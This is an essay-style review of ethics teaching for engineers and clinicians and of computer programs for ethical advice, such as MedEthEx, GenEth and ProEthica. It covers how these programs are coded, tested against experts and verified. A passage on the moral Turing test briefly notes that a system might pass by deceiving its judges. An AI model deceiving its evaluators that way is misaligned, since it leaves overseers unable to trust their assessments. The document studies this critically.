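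The team designed the software so that going through the boxes once, mechanically, was not enough. Students had to apply two theories, which may give different answers, and then say in the reflection step which answer they trusted. This approach seems sound but limited, because "Which evaluation gave the best result?" is also a question in a box, and a tired student can answer it in one line.

Aristotle's virtue ethics concerns a person's character and the good life, which are hard to reduce to steps. The team knew that methods of case analysis usually leave it out for that reason, but they wrote a procedure for it anyway because they thought students should learn a way of thinking about technology that was neither utilitarian nor Kantian.

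Caroline Whitbeck (1995), in *Teaching Ethics to Scientists and Engineers*, makes the more basic criticism that teachers often present a moral problem as a multiple-choice question, typically a forced choice between two unacceptable options. She compares moral problems to design problems, such as designing a bridge, where the engineer isn't limited to two bad options. Besides staying silent or calling the authorities, Harry could get the water tested or find out whether anyone has priced a cheaper method of disposal. Agora's fourth step follows the same thinking by having students invent options before they narrow them down. A good new option can make the dilemma much less severe.

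Students who invent their own options are still working on a problem that someone else has defined. *What Does Knowledge Have to do with Ethics?* points out that teaching cases are often designed to highlight particular principles, so students put little effort into working out what the problem is. Engineers at work don't get a description with the irrelevant details already removed. Agora had an exercise in formulating the moral problem, but students normally worked from the teacher's description, which already included the facts that mattered.

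One solution is for students to write the cases themselves. The Online Ethics Center's *Using Student-Authored Case Studies to Teach Bioengineering Ethics* describes a required 14-week course, developed by Pinkus, in which each student writes a case based on her own research and analyses it with methods from the course. She has to notice an ethical problem before she can fill in anything. But because each case is different, the teacher can't enter one model answer in advance, and somebody has to read them all.

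## Do students reason better about cases after such teaching?

Researchers judged students' reasoning rather than their verdicts, because two sensible people may reach opposite verdicts on the same dilemma. But the researchers meant different things by "better" reasoning. Some took people trained in ethics as the model. Others had raters grade written analyses against a list of criteria, or gave students a test derived from a theory of moral development. A student can improve by one of these standards and get worse by another.

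### How trained ethicists answer

Ashley and Keefer asked 14 pupils at a leading suburban high school near Pittsburgh and six graduate students of medical ethics to respond to 12 dilemmas about disclosing information. Both groups wrote what the person in each story should do and why.

In one story, Dr Lewis thinks that an elderly patient needs a longer rest in hospital, away from her demanding family. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, pays for three days at most, so he must decide whether to report a more serious condition than she has. One graduate student said he should not, because that would cheat everyone who pays for the system. Another started from the doctor's duty to provide adequate care and concluded that Dr Lewis should first look for honest solutions, such as the hospital's fund for free care, and report a more serious condition only if they all failed.

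Ashley and Keefer sorted the answers by their justification, which could be a general principle, the consequences or an obligation that comes with the person's role. They also graded how elaborate each answer was:

- **Level A:** a recommended action with a justification.
- **Level B:** the same, plus the conditions the advice depends on or its practical consequences.
- **Level C:** a justified recommendation that also describes facts that would have called for a different action, or rejects another action with reasons and proposes an alternative.

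The graduate students relied on role-specific obligations in 68% of their 63 answers, and did so at level C in nearly 40%. The pupils relied on them in 28% of their 149 answers, and at level C in about 3%. The graduate students were also more likely to explain what would have changed their answer. But Ashley and Keefer only recorded whether people volunteered such conditions. They didn't change a fact in Dr Lewis's story and ask again to see whether people followed the conditions they had stated.

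The pair had expected the graduate students to compare cases explicitly, as casuists recommend, and had chosen dilemmas that made this easy, but even they rarely did so. They may have made comparisons without writing them down, but the result still fits poorly with a program like Truth-Teller, whose whole output was a comparison.

The results were preliminary, and nobody had yet checked whether two coders would classify the answers the same way. The two groups differed in age and medical knowledge as well as ethical training, so the study can't show that teaching caused the difference. A sophisticated answer also isn't necessarily a good one. The second answer about Dr Lewis, which Ashley and Keefer use to illustrate the role-based strategy, ends by allowing him to deceive an insurer.

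Knowledge of the field probably explains part of the difference. In Rosa Pinkus's bioengineering course, 13 students who were close to finishing a thesis wrote cases about their own research. On average, they correctly defined and applied about three quarters of the ethical concepts they used. Less advanced students who wrote about their research area did so for about half. The first group knew their subject better, but they had also spent longer in graduate school.

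### Grading a written analysis

Pinkus also helped to develop a set of grading criteria for engineering students. Shuman, Sindelar and colleagues (2004), in *Can Our Students Recognize and Resolve Ethical Dilemmas?*, describe five criteria, each with five levels. One of their cases concerns a highway engineer who must decide whether to cut down old trees to reduce accidents, although environmentalists object. Suppose a student writes this invented answer:

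> The engineer has to choose between old trees and drivers' lives. There have been accidents on this road, and environmentalists want to keep the trees. But his code puts public safety first, so he should cut the trees down.

A grader might score it like this:

| Criterion | What level 5 requires | Grade for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Identifies and frames the key dilemmas | 3: frames the obvious dilemma but no others |
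| Information | Makes assumptions and justifies them | 2: lists facts without asking what is missing, such as the drivers' speed |
| Analysis | Weighs the risks of each option and may cite similar cases | 2: applies a rule with little argument |
| Perspective | Considers the employer, the profession and society as well as the individual | 3: mentions the environmentalists but concentrates on the drivers |
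| Resolution | Considers public safety and finds a middle way | 2: applies the rule and stops |

The average is 2.4, almost the same as the 2.41 that 120 real students scored across three cases. First-year students averaged 2.37 and final-year students 2.47, so several years of engineering education seem to have made little difference. Only 17 of the 120 had taken an ethics course, and whether they had taken one was almost unrelated to their scores.

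Shuman and colleagues found a more encouraging result among 39 students in an ethics-related course at Pittsburgh. Their average rose by 0.47 of a level between the first day and the end of term. Thirty students improved, eight got worse and one stayed the same. The study had no control group, and the students analysed different cases at the end, which may have been easier. In the later test, 120 students scored no higher on the trees case, used at the end of the course, than on the two cases used at the start, which suggests that it was not easier. Nobody made the same check for the other final case.

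The raters could also have been biased. The researchers transcribed the answers to hide handwriting and names, but a rater who knew which cases came last could still tell which answers were supposed to be better.

The criteria also favour "win-win" solutions, which is how they describe the top level for resolution. Shuman (2024), in *Searching for the Ethical Engineer*, recalls that the group wanted students to resolve situations without whistleblowing. That is often sensible, and a crash barrier might well save both the trees and the drivers. But the BART engineers had already tried memos to their managers. A student who concluded that no middle way remained might deserve full marks for seeing that, yet the answer would not match the description of the top level.

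### What the standard tests score

Because grading essays takes time, Shuman and colleagues hoped to automate it. They had students rate 25 ready-made statements about each case, and planned to train a model to predict the essay grades from the ratings. A weakness of this method, and of the two standard tests, is that a student may recognise a good point she would never have thought of herself.

The older test is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Its second version, the DIT-2, presents five dilemmas, each with 12 statements about what matters in the decision. The respondent rates the statements and ranks the four most important. None of the dilemmas is about engineering. The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT) uses the same format with six technical dilemmas.

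Freeborn, Sweeney and Major (2026), in *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)*, explain how the scoring works. Pre-conventional statements concern the respondent's own interests, conventional ones concern laws and social conventions, and post-conventional ones concern universal principles of justice. The test also includes a few nonsensical statements to identify people who aren't taking it seriously.

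The P score measures how highly someone ranks post-conventional statements. On each dilemma, a first place earns four points, a second place three, a third two and a fourth one, for a maximum of ten. A student who ranks post-conventional statements first and third on all six dilemmas gets 6 × 6 = 36 points out of 60, so P = 0.6.

The N2 score also rewards her for rating pre-conventional statements low:

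N2 = P + 3 × (mean post-conventional rating − mean pre-conventional rating) / standard deviation of those ratings

If the two means are 4 and 3 and the standard deviation is 1, her N2 is 0.6 + 3 = 3.6. Since P can't exceed 1, the ratings usually make up most of the N2 score.

Neither formula includes what the student decided to do, so two people could choose opposite actions and get the same score. That is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it means that a higher score doesn't imply better decisions.

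The tests also tell respondents that there is a dilemma. The Online Ethics Center's *Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)* describes an instrument that researchers at Georgia Tech developed after running into problems with the DIT-2. It measures whether students notice ethical issues at all, which is a large part of the task at work. In *Encounters With Engineering Ethics*, Jesiek, Stepback and colleagues interviewed a young engineer they call Bart, who worked at a chemical waste plant. He found worrying levels of chlorine in one sample, while another looked acceptable. His team's calculations suggested that the plant was within its permit, but by then most of the material had already been incinerated. Asking students to rank 12 statements cannot show whether they would have spotted the discrepancy in time.

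The theory behind the scores is also in tension with the Pittsburgh idea of expertise. Ashley and Keefer treated close attention to a professional's particular obligations as a sign of experience. On the ESIT, an engineer who gives priority to the rules of her profession may be choosing "conventional" statements, which earn no points towards P. This depends partly on how each statement is worded, but a course could plausibly make students reason more like Ashley and Keefer's graduate students without raising their P scores.

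### The professors' scores

Freeborn and colleagues gave the ESIT to engineering faculty at the University of Alabama and analysed 38 usable responses. The 20 who taught some ethics had a mean P of 0.42, against 0.40 for the other 18. The difference was not statistically significant. (The text gives it as 0.241, but the paper's own table makes it 0.024.)

Both groups scored below the published averages for students, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.57. One student group, mostly first-years, averaged 0.52. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that the professors had little ethics training, and that those who taught the subject mainly covered contracts, laws, standards and professional integrity.

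This may be right, but the score may also penalise professional knowledge. In the case about industrial lubricants leaking into groundwater, 24 of the 38 professors ranked a conventional statement first. Somebody who knows that the law covers such leaks has good reason to rank such a statement first. The professors were paid volunteers from one university, and nobody tested whether they differed significantly from the students, so the study can't establish that the professors reason worse than first-years. But its results make it harder to treat a small rise in P as proof that a student has become a better engineer.

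### The Purdue modules

At Purdue University, researchers built an ethics course for graduate engineers around four online cases, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Kisselburgh, Hess and Zoltowski, in *Assessing a Scaffolded, Interactive, and Reflective Analysis Framework for Developing Ethical Reasoning*, call the modules scaffolded, meaning that they gave students a lot of support at first and less later. Students used the four principles of medical ethics throughout. Each case had six stages:

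1. Learn the facts from videos and readings.
2. Write about the case from their own perspective and those of other people involved.
3. Compare the perspectives and principles in a discussion.
4. Study the opinions of technical and ethical experts, which the designers chose to create conflict.
5. Reach a decision and justify it, partly in a group report.
6. Write about how they had reasoned.

Sixty-one students took the course between 2013 and 2015. Kisselburgh and colleagues divided them into a "pilot" group of 30 and an "experimental" group of 31. The two groups took slightly different versions of the course, and the researchers describe no comparison group that didn't take it.

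The students took the DIT-2 and the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, which resembles the ESIT in format, before and after the teaching. Both groups improved significantly on the engineering test, with moderate effects, but neither improved significantly on the DIT-2.

Practice with the format is unlikely to explain the gain, since it should have helped on both tests. The students may have learned to reason about engineering in particular, which was the purpose of the course. They may also have become familiar with the considerations that earn credit on an engineering test. Because the study had no comparison group, their other courses and experiences that term could also account for some of the gain.

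### Was it the software?

Kisselburgh and colleagues compared students' gains with their ratings of the course's components to try to find out which parts mattered. Students who rated the reflective activities as more effective tended to gain more, while those who rated the interactive activities, such as discussions, higher tended to gain less. Ratings of the scaffolding were not significantly related to gains. The full model explained 27% of the variation in gains according to the results section, or 32% according to the abstract.

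Because these figures describe students' opinions of activities that nearly all of them had done, they can't show that reflection caused the gains or that discussion held students back. The experimental group ranked class discussions, live or on video, first for understanding ethics, followed by the case videos. They ranked the final written reflection far down the list.

The course had 45 students who worked entirely online and 16 who also attended a weekly class. The mode of study did not significantly predict gains, which suggests the online version was not much worse. The comparison is limited, though, because most of the fully online students were taking professional master's degrees while most of the others were doing doctorates, and both groups did most of their work online.

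Studies with better comparisons mostly test teaching methods, not computer programs. *The effect of teaching medical ethics on medical students' moral reasoning* compared lectures, case studies and a control group. Both kinds of teaching raised scores more than no teaching, but the advantage of case studies over lectures was not significant after adjusting for students' starting scores. In *Learner Outcome Attainment in Teaching Applied Ethics versus Case Methodology*, Huschle (2012) found that students in a case-based course did better on moral decision-making than students in a course that surveyed theories. According to a review cited by Jesiek and colleagues, researchers still know little about how to teach with cases or which approach suits which goal.

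Teaching can therefore raise scores, and working on cases may help with decisions in particular, but none of these studies isolates a benefit from software. The Purdue program came with discussion, feedback, written reflection and weeks of attention to ethics, any of which might have produced the gain. To isolate the software's effect, a researcher would have to give two groups the same cases, teacher and hours of work, but let only one group use the program. The trial of MedEthEx Online came closer to this than the Purdue study, and found similar overall exam scores with and without the program.

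## Who turns the story into data, and can language models do it?

Students in these courses usually worked from a case that a teacher had already tidied up. Cases for the advisory programs needed far more preparation. Before Truth-Teller, SIROCCO or MedEthEx could run, a person had to choose which facts of a story to enter, what category each one belonged to and sometimes how strongly it applied. In making these choices, the coder often settled much of the moral question before the program started.

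### One digit in MedEthEx

MedEthEx's rule is short enough to show how much can depend on one entry. In the training case of the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and will probably die without it, accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy. The table shows what happens if a health worker enters +1 instead and changes nothing else. It lists the differentials in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

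| Autonomy score for accepting | Differentials for accepting | Differentials for trying again | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4, −4, +3 | +4, +4, −3 | Accept the refusal |
| +1 | −4, −4, +2 | +4, +4, −2 | Try again to persuade him |

With +2, accepting satisfies the clause that protects fully autonomous refusals. With +1, it satisfies no clause, while trying again satisfies two.

The man, the infection and the drug are the same in both rows. On Anderson and colleagues' scale, the only difference is whether the health worker believes the man's decision is fully autonomous. Health workers could easily disagree about this, because a decision is not fully autonomous if it results from pressure by others or from values that will probably change. The man in the training case has held his beliefs for a long time. But if he had joined the religion last spring, or if his brother answered for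 him whenever the doctor came in, one nurse might enter +2 and another +1.

MedEthEx's advice depends much more on the autonomy entry than on the entries for harm and benefit. Among its 18 possible profiles, nine pairs differ only in autonomy, and the advice changes in seven of them. Another 24 pairs differ only by one level of harm or benefit, and the advice changes in three.

The questions in the team's planned interface would help by moving part of the judgement from the nurse to the people who wrote the questions, and would probably make different nurses' entries more alike. But the nurse would still have to judge, in some form, whether the man's values are likely to last. The team chose medicine partly because health workers would probably have the information needed to judge such things. The nurse may well have that information and still not know whether to enter a 1 or a 2.

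The need for codable input also influenced which ethical theory a program used. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, the paper on METHAD, lists several practical approaches available to clinical ethicists, including casuistry, narrative ethics and feminist ethics. METHAD's builders chose principlism because its factors are common to all types of case and could be translated into machine-readable values. That is a good engineering reason, but it is not evidence that principlism gives better answers. The choice also put any patient's story that didn't fit those factors at a disadvantage before data entry began.

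### Would two coders agree?

Little published evidence exists on how long coding took or how often two people coded a case the same way. McLaren and Ashley took the problem most seriously. They used a restricted language, built a web tool for entering cases and tested small variations in a description. Neither the Andersons' team nor the METHAD team describes a test in which two clinicians independently scored the same patient.

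Such a test would be simple, though a raw percentage of agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose two nurses each assess the same 100 refusals, each marks 80 as fully autonomous, and they agree on 84 patients. Two nurses who assigned the same numbers of marks at random would agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

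A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these imaginary nurses are halfway between the two. For the 16 patients they disagree about, MedEthEx would give the two nurses opposite advice whenever refusing the treatment risked harm. No improvement to the learned rule could fix that, because MedEthEx would be applying the rule correctly to two different descriptions of the same patient.

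### Deciding what is relevant

The coder faces a version of a more general difficulty called the frame problem. It began as a technical question in logic about how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers now also use the name for the problem of working out which of countless facts and consequences are relevant. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots. The first fails at its task because it misses an obvious implication of what it is doing. The second considers implications but gets lost in irrelevant ones. The third is too busy listing the implications it should ignore to act.

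Briggs, a researcher at Tufts University, adds an example that involves almost no ethics. A robot in a room with several towers of soda cans has one moral rule: not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower, but if it is told to turn towards the red tower and go straight, it drives into it, because nobody has programmed it to infer that this will knock the tower over. The programmer can add that inference, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it.

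The robot can also apply the right rule to the wrong facts. For example, the operator might falsely tell it that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green, or that the owner has just given him the tower. If the programmers make the robot distrust anyone who gives a forbidden order, it will also stop listening to people who have honestly forgotten which tower is whose.

Briggs complains that work on machine ethics, including Guarini's network, assumed that the morally relevant details would already be available in usable form. An advisory program could make that assumption more safely than a robot, because its user supplied the details. But the user then had to solve the frame problem, and also had a stake in the answer. An engineer who wanted support for going to the newspapers could tell SIROCCO that his managers had rejected his warning, when they had asked him for more data.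 He might sincerely believe this, since people in a dispute often remember such a request as a rejection.

A language model can read the engineer's memos and the managers' replies directly, so it could take over some of the selection. But research on language models and ethical cases often starts after that stage. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) describes an experiment with 51 research ethics cases, each with a short expert opinion. The models responded to descriptions written by someone who already knew where the difficulty lay, so the experiment could test how well they analysed a dilemma, but not whether they would have noticed one.

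### ProEthica's three passes

ProEthica has a language model draft the coding of cases, whereas SIROCCO needed people to code them. It builds on the approach that McLaren described in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), in which principles get their meaning from decided cases. Rauch first presented ProEthica in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (2025), as a system under development that would assist professionals without replacing their judgement. Rauch and Weber demonstrated a later version in 2026.

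The demonstration uses case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer who has to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure and write a report on a contaminant. A's mentor, who used to check A's drafts, has retired. A uses AI software for the first time, for both jobs. A checks the report thoroughly but only skims the designs. The client finds that the designs have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

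ProEthica relies on an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary that defines each type of thing the system can record and how the types relate. The definitions limit what the language model may produce. In each of three passes, the model extracts certain components from the text and the system checks whether they match an existing class in the ontology. A user reviews any that don't. Rauch and Weber report these results for case 24-2:

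| Pass | Component | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Context | Roles | 4 | Engineer, client |
| | States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| | Resources | 29 | A provision of the NSPE code |
| 2. Norms | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
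| 3. Time | Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

The numbers add up to 133, although Rauch and Weber give the total as 134 in their text. The third pass also produced 12 time relations, such as a request coming before a decision, and six causal chains.

The order of the passes reflects how the components relate to each other. A role such as engineer comes with principles, which lead to specific obligations. States and resources describe the situation in which those obligations apply. Events prompt actions, while capabilities and constraints limit what the person can or may do.

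Over the three passes, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. Nine interventions for 133 entities could mean that the model's draft was very good, or that the user accepted it too readily. Rauch and Weber don't compare the result with a person's independent coding or a second run of the model on the same case. They also don't mention the user adding any entity that the model had missed, and a reviewer can spot a strange entry in a list much more easily than a missing one.

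They don't say how long the review took. If a careful user spent 30 seconds on each entity, case 24-2 would take more than an hour. NSPE's archive has more than 650 opinions, which would take about 720 hours at that rate. That may be much less time than coding them by hand, but it is still a lot of work for a professional society.

### What the Board actually decided

Some of the published examples fit the Board's opinion badly. "Client requests AI design" is listed as an event, but the client asked only for a report and designs, and using AI was Engineer A's idea. This may just be a clumsy label. The example of a resource is code provision II.1.a, which is not among the nine provisions the Board lists for the case. It could be a misprint for II.1.c, on confidential information, which the Board does list.

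The entry on competence, "Engineer lacks AI competence", is more important. It has some support, since Engineer A had never used the software. But the Board contrasted A with an engineer in an earlier case who had no relevant experience and had offered to design facilities with the help of a CD-ROM. The Board considered A "not incompetent". It objected to the designs because A had failed to stay in "responsible charge" of them, which would have meant directing the design work throughout and checking the result properly.

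ProEthica's causal chain nevertheless runs from a lack of competence to a violated obligation. In its second phase, which analyses the extracted material, the system filed the case under a pattern called "AI competence boundary violation". It also listed five actions A could have taken, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Both suit an engineer who can't do the job. An engineer who knows groundwater well might find the case under that label and conclude that it doesn't apply, although the opinion is a warning to engineers who know their subject but skim what the software produces.

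A human coder could have made the same mistake, and the opinion is hard to code in places. The Board says in its discussion that the AI software had shaped A's work so much that disclosure to the client was warranted under the code of ethics, but it formally concludes that A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract required it. One coder might record a duty to disclose and another might leave it out, and each could quote the Board in support. A language model also has to choose one reading or record both, and the user may not notice the choice without checking the opinion.

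### Finding what the Board had not written down

The text of case 24-2 included the Board's own analysis, which made ProEthica's task much easier because many of the principles and obligations were already stated there. Extracting them accurately is useful for organising an archive. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) did similar work, also using a language model in its survey of disciplinary complaints to Quebec's professional order of engineers. But an engineer or a committee with a new problem has no Board analysis to extract from.

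The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the system can find a consideration that the Board did not mention, or even one that the Board did mention, without being given the Board's analysis. Confidentiality in case 24-2 would make a good test. The "Facts" section records only that Engineer A put information from the client into the software, with no mention of privacy or permission. The Board noticed in its discussion that this amounted to making the client's private information public. A researcher could give ProEthica only the facts and see whether "obtain the client's consent" appears among the obligations. A current language model might well find it, but the opinion is on the web, so the model may have read the answer in training. A convincing test would need cases that the Board has decided but not yet published.

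Even the facts alone have already been selected. The Board chose to mention that the mentor had retired and that A had sealed the draft report, and a reader can guess from such details where the trouble lies. A real complaint might arrive as forty emails and two incompatible accounts of a meeting. Rauch and Weber plan an interface for users' own scenarios, which would bring the system closer to handling such complaints, but a user who writes a neat scenario has, like the Board, already done much of the coding.

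### The test on 119 cases

ProEthica's retrieval has had a larger test than its extraction. In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) used 119 Board cases to test how well several methods recovered the precedents the Board had cited. The structured methods represent each of the nine components separately, so a user can see whether two cases scored as similar because of shared principles, analogous roles or something else. The plain alternative compares embeddings of whole sections of text and gives no such explanation.

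The structured methods recovered cited precedents at three to eight times the rate of random selection. The comparison with section-based embedding is more interesting, because any competent method should beat random selection. The abstract gives no separate figure for section-based embedding, so it isn't clear by how much the structured methods beat it.

How much "three to eight times" helps a user depends on how many suggestions she sees. With 119 cases, each one has 118 possible precedents. A program that suggests ten at random will find about 8.5% of the cited ones on average (10 / 118). Three times that is about 25%, and eight times is about 68%. If it suggests only five, the same multiples give about 13% and 34%. At three times the random rate, an engineer who relied on the tool would miss most of the precedents the Board cited.

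This kind of test may also have a leak. The Board usually describes the earlier cases it cites. Its discussion of case 24-2, for example, includes a long paragraph on the engineer with the CD-ROM. If the extraction covers that paragraph, some details of the precedent end up in the description of the new case, and the two will look more alike than they would have before the Board wrote its opinion. Searching with only the facts would prevent this, but it is unclear from the abstract whether Rauch and Weber did so. Section-based embedding could benefit from the same leak, so the leak might not explain the advantage of the structured methods, but it could make all the methods look more useful for a new case than they are.

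Comparing these multiples with SIROCCO's results wouldn't show which system is better. The two tests used different collections of cases, and the random baseline changes with the size of the collection. SIROCCO had to predict provisions of the code as well as past cases, and McLaren and Ashley compared it with competing programs, not with chance. It also searched using chronologies of facts that people had coded. A fair comparison would give both systems the same cases and the same facts, and count their suggestions in the same way.

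### Would it help a committee?

Rauch and Weber present ProEthica as a tool for professional ethics committees, so its real test is whether it helps a committee do better work. In his 2025 paper, Rauch planned to evaluate it against expert-annotated cases and to run pilot studies of its usability and practitioners' trust in it. In his June 2026 dissertation, Rauch reports that evaluators with engineering training looked at five views of a case that the system generates from the extracted components, and judged each view helpful.

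That is encouraging, but people often find a clear summary helpful whether or not it is right. An evaluator might have found the display very clear even though it filed case 24-2 as a failure of competence. To test whether ProEthica improves decisions, researchers could give several committees the same undecided cases, let half of the committees use the tool, and ask outside experts to look for missed considerations and misused precedents without knowing which committees used it. They should also record how often the committees corrected the extraction. If corrections were rare, the language model would have taken over the coder's influence on the outcome, and the committees might not realise how much of each case the extraction had already settled.

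## What does agreement with experts show?

The people who built the earlier systems tested what their programs produced, not what anyone did with it. They usually compared the output with the judgements of experts, but the experts were not always independent of the project:

| System | Who set the standard | Items | Were test items also training items? | Were builders among the judges? | Did anyone observe a user's decision? |
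|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Five ethicists, who graded texts | 25 program texts, 2 human texts | The program did not learn | No, but at least two had links to the work or its builders | No |
| MedEthEx | The project team | 14 | No | Yes | No |
| Guarini's larger network | Guarini | 267 | No | Yes | No |
| MoralDM | Participants in psychology studies | 8, then 12 | No | No | No |
| GenEth | Five ethicists | 28 | 17 of the 28 | One of the five | No |
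| METHAD | Casebook solutions and the team's ethicists | 69 | No, except perhaps variations of cases | In part | No |

McLaren and Ashley evaluated SIROCCO by comparing its suggestions with the NSPE board's own citations, without using a panel of judges. Rauch and Weber later made the same kind of comparison with 119 cases.

These evaluations have obvious weaknesses, but many similar projects reported no evaluation at all. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveyed programs for ethical decisions and found no evaluation in nearly half of the papers whose programs started from rules or theories. Researchers who evaluated their work often invented their own criteria. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, called objective validation an unresolved problem.

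### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version limited to conversations about morality. This version tests how well a machine talks about right and wrong, but many people think conduct matters more. So they also described a version in which the judge reads accounts of what a person and a machine did, without details that would identify the machine.

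A machine could fail that version by behaving too well. If the person sometimes lies to get out of trouble and the machine never does, judges will soon spot the machine. To avoid this problem, judges in the comparative moral Turing test instead decide which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the person. This is a low standard, because a machine could pass by behaving as badly as people do. It could also pass despite one terrible act if it behaved slightly better than the person the rest of the time.

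McLaren and Ashley had already done something similar in 1995, when their graders read Truth-Teller's texts mixed with two by human writers, without knowing which were which. The Andersons credit the 2000 article as the inspiration for their Ethical Turing Test, but their test is less like the comparative version, because their ethicists answered the same questions as the program instead of comparing a machine with a person.

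In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz reject imitation as a basis for evaluation because a system might pass by deceiving the judge, or despite reasoning poorly or behaving less well than it could. They prefer verification, in which people check the decision process itself. This requires builders to make the system transparent and to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions.

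*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) defends the test, replying that it may still be useful if the aim is only to align machines with human values, not to create moral agents. An advisory program doesn't need to be a moral agent either, so by the same reasoning, part of Arnold and Scheutz's criticism doesn't apply to it. But poor reasoning is as serious a fault in an adviser as in a moral agent. Bohn also defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and published a further defence in 2025.

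### What verification can find

Zhong and colleagues describe a verification example involving a robot, a human and a dangerous hole. Researchers proved that the robot chooses an action it predicts will end with the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action. They used model checking, in which a computer examines every possible run of a modelled program instead of a sample.

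A similar check would have been useful for GenEth's driving rule, which depends on five duty differentials. On the final scales, collision, speed and harm range from −4 to +4, while lane and autonomy range from −2 to +2. A computer can quickly check all 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 combinations. In 12,995 of them, or 71%, the rule prefers each of the two actions to the other. Many of these would never occur on a road, and one is a genuine tie, but they include the case in which the car can either stay in its lane and hit a person or swerve and miss her. The Ethical Turing Test did not reveal this problem, since Anderson and Anderson report that the system gave a definite verdict on all 28 questions.

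A check of this kind can show only that a program meets a specification, which a person has to write. It cannot determine whether the car should swerve. Engineers call this verification and distinguish it from validation, which checks that the specification is what people need. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the Ethical Turing Test as a way to validate a machine's behaviour. A system needs both verification and validation, because a rule can be consistent but wrong, or match 28 verdicts and still contradict itself in other cases.

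### Leaving out the disputed cases

Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They also think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. On that view, it makes sense to train and test a program on cases with an agreed answer.

People seldom need advice on easy cases, so testing an advisory program only on easy cases can overstate how often it will agree with experts in use. Suppose a program agrees with experts in 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, where a hard case is one on which experts agree only after a long discussion. It would score 95% on a test with only easy cases. If four in five of the cases that nurses bring to it are hard, it will agree with the experts only 67% of the time (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60).

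*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) objects that keeping machines out of disputed cases doesn't avoid the moral problem, because not acting is also a choice. This objection is more serious for a car than for an adviser. A car that makes no decision may still hit someone, but if an adviser gives no answer, the nurse decides as she would have without it.

But an adviser can withhold its answer in disputed cases only if it can detect that they are disputed, and the Andersons' learned rules did not provide a way to do this. MedEthEx recommended an action for all 18 of its profiles. GenEth's driving rule endorses at least one of the two actions in all 18,225 combinations. When it endorses both, the Andersons interpret this as a tie, not as a sign that ethicists disagree.

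They have a better defence, which is that a formal system can locate the disagreement. Two ethicists who disagree about the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds might differ in any of these ways:

- **Features.** One counts his responsibility to his young children, and the other doesn't.
- **Degrees.** One gives his autonomy a score of +2, and the other gives it +1.
- **Weights.** They agree on every feature and score but still reach opposite verdicts.

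This is useful because each kind of disagreement needs a different discussion. Asking the man how long he has held his beliefs might settle a disagreement about degrees, but no further fact about him will settle one about weights. Two people who only repeat their verdicts may never find out whether they disagree about degrees or about weights.

The Andersons could have demonstrated this with the Ethical Turing Test, in which 17 of the ethicists' answers differed from the program's. They report which questions the answers differed on, but not whether the ethicists disagreed about features, degrees or weights. Multiple-choice answers don't contain that information, so the Andersons would have had to ask the ethicists afterwards.

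### The right verdict for the wrong reason

GenEth's hay bale case shows that a system can match the experts' verdict but explain it wrongly. Anderson and Anderson's graph links the decision to take over to the clause on preventing collisions, which concerns damage to vehicles, although the two actions differ far more in the harm to people. The final rule also has a clause on harm that this case satisfies, but a passenger given the graph's explanation would think the car had acted to protect the vehicles. A test that counts matching verdicts would still score this case as a complete success.

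The Andersons can fairly reply that their system makes such mistakes easy to find, because anyone can trace a verdict to the clause behind it and dispute that clause. A neural network's verdicts are harder to trace. But the five ethicists were asked only to choose an action in each multiple-choice question, not to evaluate the clauses. Almost twenty years earlier, Truth-Teller's graders had judged the program's comparisons of reasons, since it gave no verdicts.

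Language models make the problem harder because they can produce a convincing justification for almost anything. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a distinction between moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. It proposes testing whether a model can defend its verdict against the critical questions that apply to its argument. If the model cites an expert, for example, a questioner might ask whether the subject is within the expert's field. Utilitarian and duty-based arguments can both score well.

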